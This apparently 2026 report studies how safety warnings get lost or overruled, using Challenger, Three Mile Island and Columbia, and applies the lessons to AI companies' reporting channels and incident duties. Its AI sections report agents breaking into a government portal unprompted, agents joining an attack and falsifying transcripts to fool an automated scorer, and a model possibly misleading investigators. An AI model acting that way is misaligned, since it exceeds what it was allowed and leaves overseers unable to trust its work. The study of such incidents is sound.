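On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest earlier launch was at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the first O-ring on that flight than on any other. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly.

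During a first teleconference at 5:45 pm, two managers at Marshall interpreted the same words differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that somebody needed to look into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to.

At the second teleconference, which started at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, and the company's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, supported him. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might then have to wait until April. The managers also had a technical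 argument, because soot had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F as well, and Boisjoly admitted he could not put a number on his concern.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked for comments, and nobody made any.

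Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The NASA managers told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. What the warning became as it moved up can be followed almost by the hour:

| Time | Who was listening | What they learned about the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 pm | Marshall's project managers (Level III) | Do not launch below 53°F |
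| 11:00 pm | The same managers | Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, so launch |
| 11:30 pm | Aldrich (Level II), by phone | Nothing; the call dealt mainly with the ships that recover the boosters |
| 5:00 am | William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, and the matter was resolved |
| 9:00 am | The team that managed the mission (Levels I and II) | Nothing; they discussed ice on the launch pad |

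Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Lucas knew a little more, but he was outside the chain of people who decided on launches, and he passed nothing on because he believed everyone agreed.

Nearly 16 hours passed between the first teleconference and the planned launch. Two of the managers who had heard the objection spoke to Aldrich by phone during that time, but the warning did not go above Level III because Mulloy considered it a Level III matter. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so he thought nobody needed a waiver and there was nothing to report. Aldrich read the programme's requirements differently and told the Commission that critical problems had to go to him and then to Moore.

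Thiokol's managers and Marshall heard the warning and overruled it, but it did not reach the people above them. The Commission considered it "highly unlikely" that those people would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Thomas said they would not have. Both judgements were made in hindsight and should be discounted somewhat. But Hardy said that night, before anyone knew the outcome, that he would not go against a contractor who recommended waiting. That makes it plausible that an unsoftened objection would also have stopped his superiors.

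Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not, and there was too little data on cold launches for either side to prove its case. Who carries the burden of proof matters in any decision to stop a system, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts puts it back on those who want a run to continue.

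### Gamblers or conformists

The simpler account of Challenger is that managers knew the danger and took a chance because they were under pressure to fly. The Commission leaned toward this account when it found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls the private conference an unethical forum for making the decision. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view has dominated discussion of the accident. In that view, managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to tell senior officials.

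In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the flight was safe enough, rather than deliberately gambling. Her central concept is the *normalisation of deviance*. The designers had not expected O-ring damage. When it first appeared, engineers studied it, found a reason to think it tolerable and flew again. After the shuttle returned safely, they came to expect the damage, so the next, slightly worse case looked like a small step, and each decision was defensible given the one before.

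She paired this with *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's divisions, specialisms and reporting rules keep people from knowing things even when nobody intends to conceal them. A top manager who reads summaries of summaries cannot see which doubts have been left out.

Much in the Commission's own record supports her. NASA and Thiokol responded to worsening damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. From July 1985 launches were under a formal restriction because of the seals, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. Because Marshall did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, it was never reported upwards through the anomaly-tracking system. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures.

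Her account fits the years before the launch better than it fits the last night. On 27 January the engineers refused to treat the cold as one more small step and plainly asked for a halt. Reinartz had Aldrich's phone number, and his own deputy suggested calling, but he decided not to. Structure alone therefore did not keep Aldrich ignorant. Reinartz may well have believed that the matter was closed, so his decision does not make him a gambler, but he could have acted otherwise within the same structure.

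If managers gambled, the remedy is to hold them responsible or replace them. But if everyone in the organisation had learned to see the damage as normal, new managers will learn to see it that way too, and it would help more to have outsiders review what counts as acceptable and to send every waiver to the most senior managers. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports Vaughan on this point. The managers of 1986 had left by then, and the accident board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the first accident.

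### Warnings to AI executives

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that no extra safeguards followed comes from the employees.

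These emails reached people at the top of the company, who answered them and carried on, so on the facts reported, executives heard the warning and rejected it. A release date can be a legitimate reason to accept a risk if somebody has estimated the risk first. The reported answer addressed the schedule but did not address whether the monitoring was good enough, which is how the deaf effect looks to the sender. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many mistaken warnings its executives had also received.

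*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the story, gives OpenAI's response at length. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. Having such channels does not answer the employees' complaint, because their warning had already reached the executives. Another channel would have helped only if it led to someone who could overrule them.

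Two employees also told the Times that staff had spent months raising concerns about the safety of testing, and that the company either dismissed them or was very slow to act. But according to 杨, OpenAI did postpone the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns from its own researchers.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter, describes older warnings about the security of OpenAI's own secrets. Starting before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employees told top leaders and the board that outsiders could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. One reason was that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects. Some of these employees became convinced that management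 cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. According to one of AsiaOne's sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, the leadership had heard the warnings for years and then made a large change within weeks of a public failure. It is hard to tell how much the earlier warnings contributed to that change.

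The most recent reports come from Anthropic and OpenAI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who know the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

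It is hard to tell in this case whether the warning was lost or rejected. A fear that an employee confides to a journalist may never have reached an executive in a form that called for a decision. But the leaders seem to have heard much of it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to a delay in training a recent model and said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Staff and executives appear to agree that there is a danger but disagree about how much to give up because of it, and a reporting channel cannot settle that disagreement. It would help if the company wrote down in advance what result would make it stop, so that both sides could later check whether that result had occurred.

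### Protected channels

A *protected channel* lets people report a concern without going through their manager and shields them from punishment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to provide one. Employees must be able to report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, and it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director need not go to that person.

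The law also bars developers from retaliating. For example, if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher in another field who sees something alarming may not be protected. The report must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. An email saying that tests are not monitored enough might not qualify.

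Bad news can weaken as it passes up through management, and the quarterly report addresses this directly by carrying a concern past every layer. A similar rule at NASA could have put Mulloy's six waivers in front of Moore. But quarterly reporting is much too slow for urgent warnings. If reports go up every 91 days and a warning arrives at a random moment, there is about a 50% chance that directors see it within 46 days, the time between the first sighting of OpenAI's message board and the leak at Hugging Face. The chance is about 15% for the 14 days that followed the port sweep, and below 1% for the 16 hours before Challenger's launch. A company may report sooner than the law requires.

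People whose superiors have turned them down can use the same report as an appeal, since directors can overrule executives. But directors may choose not to. The employees who complained about OpenAI's security had already gone to the board.

Companies' own policies vary. OpenAI opened an anonymous line in April 2024 that staff can call at any hour, and its policy prohibits retaliation and confirms the right to report to government agencies. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy. This suits complaints about harassment or leaks, but a researcher who thinks a test is too dangerous to continue may not be alleging a breach, and those teams are not the obvious people to stop the test. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models, Anthropic promised staff an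 anonymous way to report breaches of those rules to the officer in charge of them. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven AI companies in summer 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

Employees also judge a channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts how a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to keep workers from voicing concerns. Digital Trends describes how the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned in a memo that foreign intelligence services might get into its systems. OpenAI said the memo had nothing to do with his dismissal. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company fired three safety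 researchers whom it accused of mishandling confidential information. The company may have been right each time, but colleagues who can't see the evidence still have to guess whether it is safe to speak, and cautious ones will assume it isn't.

There seem to be no public figures on how many reports AI companies receive through their reporting lines or how many lead to a change, but there are some from other industries. NAVEX, a firm that runs reporting lines for employers, found that in 2023 the median organisation received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees, and that investigators confirmed about 45% of those they could resolve. So employees do use such lines, and their concerns are often confirmed. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports at more than a thousand American companies and found that those with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them.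 This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most such reports concern matters like harassment or fraud, where a few weeks' delay does less harm than it would with an AI system that is still running.

A case from September 2026 shows how an official channel can fail while an informal one works. Patrick Wardle's security foundation found a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private conversations on a compromised computer, and reported it through OpenAI's official bug bounty programme. According to 杨, Wardle told the Times that the report sat there for a long time. It reached the right engineers, who then fixed the flaw, only after he privately contacted OpenAI's head of security and people he knew at the company. OpenAI says it acts on outside reports immediately. Someone without contacts at the company would presumably have had to keep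 waiting.

Anonymity removes the fear of being seen as the source of bad news, but it also hides the reporter's credibility and role, which made participants in the deaf-effect experiments take a report seriously. Companies can reduce this problem by having a named person, whose job is to report bad news, check each anonymous report and present it to the executives as her own finding. She needs enough standing to survive their displeasure, and they need to answer her in writing so that, if they refuse to act, there is a record of what they knew and when.

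## How information fails to reach those who could use it

A company may fail to act on what its staff know even if it protects people who speak up and its executives answer every concern in writing. This happens when one group has the facts, another has the power to use them, and neither realises what the other is missing.

### Turner's incubation period

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official British accident reports from 1965 to 1975. He found that disasters usually follow a long *incubation period*, often of years, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger pile up unnoticed or misunderstood. Some of the information that would have helped is unknown to everyone. But often somebody has it and misses its importance, or several people each have a part and never combine them, or it fits none of the categories people use for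 hazards.

One of his main cases was a crash at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968. A lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer was moving slowly over a railway crossing when an express train hit it, killing 11 people. The crossing had automatic barriers, then new in Britain, and trains could arrive 24 seconds after the warning lights came on, but the lorry needed about a minute to cross. British Railways knew about the 24 seconds and had installed a telephone so that drivers of slow vehicles could call the signalman first. The lorry's crew and police escort knew how slow it was, but not that they had to phone.

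Turner used the term *variable disjunction of information* for situations in which people dealing with the same problem have different information about it, and giving all of it to everybody would take more time and effort than they can spare.

He studied only disasters, though. Facts are also scattered in organisations that never have a disaster, so finding scattered facts after an accident does not prove that the scattering caused it. His account is more convincing when one can trace a particular fact from the person who had it towards the person who needed it, and see where it stopped.

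### Three Mile Island

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it then stuck open for more than two hours while cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut them back within minutes, and about half of the core eventually melted.

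The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the water level in the *pressuriser*, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. When a valve at the top of this tank is open, the level in the tank can rise while the reactor runs dry. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So when they saw the level rising, they reduced the flow.

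Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same mistake 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no damage. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, traced what happened to information about the incident.

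| Date | What happened | Days before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1977 | Davis-Besse operators cut back the emergency pumps while a valve is stuck open | 550 |
| 1 November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, proposes new guidance for operators | 512 |
| 9 February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who manages the company's analysis of emergency cooling, writes a stronger memo | 412 |
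| 3 August 1978 | Donald Hallman, a manager in the customer service department, asks another group to settle an objection | 237 |
| 22 March 1979 | James Creswell, a federal inspector, takes his concerns about Davis-Besse to two of the regulator's commissioners | 6 |

Dunn wrote that at higher power the core might well have been left without water and damaged, which he called "a very serious matter". He proposed that once the emergency pumps had started, operators should leave them on until temperature and pressure showed that the water was safely below boiling point.

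Dunn could not send instructions to power stations because that was the customer service department's job. The department's staff feared that the pumps would fill the whole system with water and damage it. Hallman therefore asked Bruce Karrasch, who headed a group that coordinated the plant's design, to decide how operators should use the pumps. When the accident happened almost eight months later, the power stations had received no new instructions.

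Kelly, Dunn and Hallman had all put their concerns in writing, and nobody had rejected them. But as the warning about a damaged core passed between departments, it had become a technical disagreement with no deadline, and each department could reasonably think another was dealing with it.

The Challenger warning had to go up to senior officials, who could have stopped the launch, but this one had to reach shift operators at another company, who could have saved the reactor. A channel to Babcock & Wilcox's directors would have helped only if they had then made sure that somebody wrote to the customers. The federal regulator was no substitute. The Commission found that the agency collected a lot of information about operating problems but had no systematic way to search it for signs of danger.

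The operators might have been confused even with better instructions, because more than a hundred alarms went off and a light on the control panel wrongly suggested that the valve had closed. But Dunn's rule required them only to leave the pumps on, whether or not they had found the leak. The Commission concluded that leaving the pumps on would have turned the accident into "a relatively insignificant incident".

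### Telling the victim

Babcock & Wilcox had a department for writing to its customers, but an AI company usually has no such connection to the owner of a website that one of its agents breaks into. After OpenAI discovered the June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it had to work out whom to tell and chose an inbox for tips from the public.

Going by the dates in Information Age's timeline, news of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email.

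The email's wording did not help officials see what was new about the incident. It reported a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", so it read like a security researcher's report. The following Monday, the agency's chief information security officer alerted other technology executives to "a potential vulnerability", much as Turner would have predicted for information that fits no category.

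Earlier notice would have been useful even though the break-in was over. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes a forensic investigation into, among other things, which other government systems the incident had affected. He announced it on 24 September, more than three months after the break-in. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian agencies could establish the full extent of the breach alone, because OpenAI could see what its agent had done and how it had reasoned, but only the agencies could search their own systems for traces.

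The breach of Australia's Medicare portal was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without human instruction, according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. That was a reason to tell senior officials quickly, even if the impact was "relatively minor", as the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described it in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better.

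### Telling the police

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT had alarmed OpenAI staff months earlier. OpenAI confirmed that it had identified the account in June 2025 and banned it. About a dozen employees had discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the police. The company decided not to because the conversations did not meet its threshold at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

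Within OpenAI, this was an overruled warning, because it reached people who could have referred the case but chose not to. For the police, it was a risk-routing failure. OpenAI could do little more than close an account, while the police could visit the person, ask questions and look for weapons. Unlike OpenAI, the police also knew that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. As at Hixon, nobody had both sets of information.

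Who made the decision is in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation. If it is true, a team responsible for the company's relations with governments and the public decided a safety question, and its members had a conflict of interest even if they meant well.

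After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it had widened its criteria for referring accounts and would now refer the same account. But the government of British Columbia has since sued the company, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a claim in the lawsuit that promised safety reforms were never made.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have reconsidered the guns, or made another visit that changed nothing. The stronger criticism of OpenAI's decision is that the company judged how imminent the danger was from conversations alone, when the police could have compared them with their own records.

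### What outside investigators could see

Outside investigators can pass on lessons from an incident to other companies and governments. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, work at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. METR lists as out of scope the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators could therefore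 explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but they had no mandate to examine what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand or what the staff did about it. Judging how the company routed its warnings would require that information.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents or look directly into OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI added a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of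 the agents' activity on the board.

Three people could not read all of this in six days. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

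This candour makes the report more trustworthy but also reveals a weakness in the arrangement. The Kemeny Commission could compel testimony and did not need Babcock & Wilcox to invite it back. But METR published its report about six weeks after the attack, while Kemeny's took seven months.

### Duties to report

Lawmakers have begun to replace such voluntary disclosure with deadlines. California's SB 53 gives the developers it covers 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

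These deadlines probably would not have applied to the Medicare breach. Under California's SB 53, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model escaped control or because somebody tampered with or stole its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that reads files on a statistics portal and injures nobody fits none of these descriptions. The final version of New York's law closely follows California's. If the deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August under California's rule or 15 August under New York's, rather than on 10 September.

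The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but as far as the investigators could tell, the falsification was aimed at an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. Even when a report is due, it goes to a state office, and SB 53 does not require the company to tell the victim.

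If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company discovers it, companies have an incentive not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed past runs. A competitor that did no such review would have had nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a minimum standard of monitoring.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline could plausibly apply even when an AI agent's break-in harmed nobody, a case that California's SB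 53 leaves out.

However, it is doubtful whether these rules cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act generally applies once a provider places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A recital, an explanatory note that guides interpretation, also excludes a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. One could argue for wider coverage based on those two conditions and the code's requirement that signatories manage risks throughout a model's life. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines arguments on both sides.

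In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told the investigators that the main model was a research model not intended for production, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public. On a narrow reading, the reporting duty could cover only about 5% of the agents involved. SB 53 is clearer, since it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

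In Australia, PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Those categories fit the Medicare breach well and apply even if nobody is hurt. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but acceptance created no reporting duty and set no start date.

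### Internal audit

A company can report only what the responsible people inside it know. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett recommends that AI companies adopt a structure common in banks and other large companies. Research and product teams manage the risks of what they build. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge these teams, and an internal audit function checks whether both groups are doing their jobs.

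Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that these auditors could find risk controls that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact point for whistleblowers.

Audits could be especially useful for warnings that nobody has rejected. An auditor at Babcock & Wilcox who asked for every safety question that had gone unanswered for two months would have found Hallman's memo in October 1978, nearly six months before the Three Mile Island accident. She could have done this without knowing whether Dunn was right about the pumps. At an AI company, an auditor could pick twenty old alerts at random and check who learned of each one, when, and whether anyone outside the company also needed to know.

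Auditors usually follow an annual plan, so they are too slow to handle a warning that needs action within days. They also need enough technical knowledge to recognise when an explanation makes no sense. Schuett himself points out that there is little empirical evidence that the three-lines structure works. *Three Lines of Defence* (Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, 2018) examines its record in finance, where banks that had all three lines still ran into serious trouble in the 2008 crisis. Each group may rely on the others to catch a problem, as Babcock & Wilcox's departments did even without a three-lines structure.

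### The case against telling everyone

Privacy is one reason for companies to limit how widely they share warnings, even after failures like these. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nearly all of them are no danger to anyone else, and many would stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected the company to report their conversations to the police. Some would also have reason to fear armed officers coming to their home. A lower threshold for referral may still be right for threats against other people, but companies would then report many users who would never have acted on what they wrote.

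Wide sharing can also help attackers. OpenAI's email described how to run commands on a government server without a password, and the hole was still open. Sending the email to every agency would have informed more officials but increased the chance of a leak before anyone had fixed the server. A company can reduce this risk by giving the technical details only to the people who will make the repair, while telling senior officials that an AI agent has broken into one of their systems.

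The third objection is volume. American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people throughout this system for *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024). They found that police often could not tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms left out important details. A platform that fears punishment for reporting too little has good reason to send everything it finds, which leaves the people who receive the reports to work out which ones are urgent.

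Aviation shares warnings across the industry without sending every warning to everyone. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs because it has no power to punish pilots. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read the reports, remove names and send alerts only to those who can fix the problem, so pilots don't have to know who needs their warnings.

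## Who has the authority to stop an AI system

A warning may reach the right department and still achieve nothing, because nobody there knows whether they are allowed to act on it. Job descriptions often leave this unclear by making someone "responsible for safety" or the "owner" of a risk, phrases that can each mean several things.

### Four kinds of authority

*Responsibility for a risk* means a person must answer for the outcome. The *right to advise* lets her give an opinion before someone else decides. The *right to stop* lets her halt a system without asking anyone first. The *right to restart* lets her decide when a halted system may run again.

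Responsibility for an AI system, knowledge of its warnings, and the authority to stop it may belong to different people. A head of research may be accountable for everything a model does in testing but never see an alert. A safety team may give excellent advice that it cannot enforce. An on-call engineer may be able to end a dangerous run but not prevent her manager from restarting it six hours later without asking why she ended it.

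There are good reasons to separate the roles of advising on whether to stop an AI system, operating the switch and being responsible for the decision. Someone who answers for a launch date, for example, is badly placed to judge alone whether to postpone it. But when a system keeps running unless somebody stops it, separating these roles can mean that nobody does. The adviser has done her job once she gives her advice. The engineer with the switch waits for an instruction from the person responsible, who assumes that the engineer would have stopped the system if the problem were serious. The system therefore keeps running, although nobody has decided that it should.

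Whether a system keeps running or stops when managers disagree matters a great deal, even when everyone pays attention. Suppose a system is dangerous and three managers, judging independently, each have an 80% chance of recognising this. If all three must agree to stop the system, they stop it 51% of the time (0.8³). If all three must agree that it is safe for it to keep running, they stop it more than 99% of the time, because it continues only if all three miss the danger (0.2³, or 0.8%).

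The stricter rule, which requires all three managers to approve continued operation, is more likely to halt a harmless system. If each manager independently has a 20% chance of wrongly seeing a danger, this rule would halt a harmless system 49% of the time. Requiring all three to agree on a stop would halt it less than 1% of the time.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged spot and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers tried to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

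Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike on the second day, but no camera had a clear view of it. The American military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and people working on the mission asked for its help three times.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
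| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration in Houston | Austin called the military to ask what a request would involve |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle's managers were not asking for images |

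NASA's agreement with the military made a flight dynamics officer in mission control responsible for requesting images, but none of the three had approached that officer. Hale and Austin called the military anyway, and on the morning of 22 January it began looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, learned of this from Austin. She asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

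Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, whether they wanted images. She said after the accident that she had not known they did. According to notes taken that day, she said NASA could not do anything about damage even if the images showed some. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the images would be.

The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's call. A manager had told them that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed images to assess the damage, but had to show that it was bad before anyone would get them images. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the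 chain of command.

The Columbia case involved all four kinds of authority, and the engineers had only the right to advise. Ron Dittemore, the programme manager, was responsible for the shuttle's safety. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about a possible request for images and deferred to Dittemore's programme. Ham and her team could have interrupted the mission to inspect the wing. The right to restart had mattered a few months earlier. After foam hit a booster during a launch in October 2002, the programme itself cleared the next shuttle to fly before anyone had solved the problem. Ham had attended the review that cleared it, and during Columbia's flight she wrote to Dittemore that the reasoning had been "lousy".

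The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before Challenger's launch. In Columbia's case, the reversal probably decided the outcome. The team estimated the damage with a tool whose test data came from pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit the wing, so they could not have used it to prove either that the wing was badly damaged or that it was sound. The Board suggests that a single manager asking for proof that Columbia was unharmed would have made a difference.

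Images would have been useful only if they had come early. In a study for the Board after the accident, NASA found that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew before their supplies ran out if managers had known of catastrophic damage before about the seventh day of the flight. The seventh day was 22 January, the day of the cancellation. Page made his request on the 17th, while there was still time to decide on a rescue, but images ordered on the 22nd might have come too late.

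### NASA's technical authority

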